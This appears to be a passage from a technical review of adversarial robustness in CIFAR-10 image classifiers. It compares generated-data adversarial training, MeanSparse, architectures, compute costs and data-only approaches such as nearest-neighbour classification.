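The data can also determine which architecture is more robust. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with various mixtures of original and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Its robust accuracy rose from 56.9% on CIFAR-10 alone to 73.8% with 90% generated images. AutoAttack usually gives a lower figure than PGD, so without generated images this transformer is probably less robust than WRN-70-16, which had 57.14% under AutoAttack. With generated images, it is slightly more robust. Some of the 17-point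 gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting, since Wu and colleagues tested the network at the end of training rather than at its peak.

The current leader on RobustBench changes the network after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the 73.71% WRN-94-16 and kept its weights fixed. They added a step before each activation function, the part of a layer that makes it nonlinear:

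new a = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise new a = a

Here a is a value inside the network, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training set. If a channel has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. Replacing values near the mean with the mean removes small variations that an attacker might exploit.

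MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, to 75.28%, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. However, the step it adds has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean, which can weaken attacks that follow the gradient. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, but the gain is small enough that an attack designed for MeanSparse might remove part of it.

### Results and costs side by side

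The next table compares WRN-70-16 trained on different data, and several architectures trained on the same 50 million EDM images. The result for PreActResNet-18, a small network, comes from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Cost is the number of images the network processes in training, counting repeats. Empty cells mean no comparable figure is available.

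| Method | Data | Architecture | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost, millions of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | PGD | 8/255 | | 0.7% | |
| Standard training | Images rebuilt with a robust network | ResNet-50 | PGD | 8/255 | | 2.0% | |
| Standard training | Easiest 60% (EasyCore) | ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.8/255 | 89.6% | 56.1% | |
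| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | | 46.95% | |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 10 |
| Adversarial training | With extra real images | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | | 65.87% | |
| Adversarial training | With 1 million DDPM images | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 86.94% | 63.58% | 20 |
| Adversarial training | With 100 million DDPM images | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 100 |
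| Adversarial training | With 50 million EDM images | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 100 |
| Adversarial training | With 50 million EDM images | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 100 |
| Adversarial training | With 50 million EDM images | ViT-B/2 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 100 |
| Adversarial training | With 50 million EDM images | ViT-L/2 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 500 |
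| Adversarial training | Images from several generators | WRN-94-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 500 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | Images from several generators | WRN-94-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 500 |

Switching from standard to adversarial training makes the largest difference, raising robust accuracy from almost zero to around 50% on the original images. Adding generated images then raises WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by as much as 13.6 points, though some of that gain comes from longer training. At 100 million processed images, the two newer architectures add less than a point.

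Adversarial training with TRADES and ten-step PGD takes about nine times as much computation per image as standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues count the computation in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. A standard training step takes about three, and an adversarial step takes about 27, of which 21 are for the attack and six for the weight update.

The cost column leaves out the compute used to generate the images. EDM needs about 20 steps per image, so 50 million images take about a billion steps. Other researchers can reuse the images, as Wu and colleagues did, which makes the generation compute per classifier much smaller.

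### Data changes without adversarial training

Extra and generated images raised robust accuracy only as additions to adversarial training, so these gains do not show that better data can replace it. Evidence for that would have to come from networks with standard training. In the table, the highest robust accuracy from changing only the data is 2.0% at 8/255, for rebuilt images. This was measured with PGD, and a stronger attack could only lower it.

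Several of the higher data-only figures have had no check with C&W or AutoAttack:

- For EasyCore with standard training, the only attack was PGD, at a tenth of the usual budget.
- For contrast, Pan and Zufelt used FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool.
- The comparison of models trained on up to 22 billion images included no gradient-based attack at all.

Researchers did test models trained on rebuilt images against stronger attacks. The 48% robust accuracy reported by Ilyas and colleagues held up under PGD on the C&W loss, but only at an L2 budget of 0.25. Li and colleagues found limited robustness under AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm.

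*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) uses AutoAttack to test distilled datasets, which condense a training set into a few artificial images per class. In its CIFAR-10 comparison, one method with 50 images per class reaches 69.8% clean accuracy and 43.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255. AutoAttack is a real test of robustness, but this budget is only an eighth of the usual one.

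Methods that select images within adversarial training have held up under stricter tests, though the gains are small. Lee and colleagues tested their method against strong attacks. The RobustBench rows in *Initial Query* also include a data-filtering method that reached 58.09% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images. It is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from the filtering, because there is no result for the same network trained on unfiltered data.

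Adversarial training also has limits. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) took a network trained to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255 and attacked it with L2 changes of up to √3,072 · 8/255, or about 1.74. Its robust accuracy fell below 5%. This budget is more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels, though Hagai and Weiss call it a slight change in the allowed perturbations. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Garaev and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network still had 66.3% accuracy under PGD, so the protection carries over to another norm when the perturbations are small.

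Hagai and Weiss also give the best argument that data alone could be enough for robustness. Their 1-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training and gives each image the label of the closest training image. It works like the classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem, but needs only the training images rather than every possible member of each class. If the closest dog is at an L2 distance of 5 and the closest frog at 6, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the label from dog to frog. Hagai and Weiss prove that if the classes are separated, their classifier becomes fully robust to L2 changes of up to half the distance between the classes as the number of training images grows without limit.

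On 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier had higher average robust accuracy than TRADES across a range of attacks. However, distinguishing two classes is much easier than choosing among ten, and the proof does not establish how many images a classifier would need for the ten-class task.
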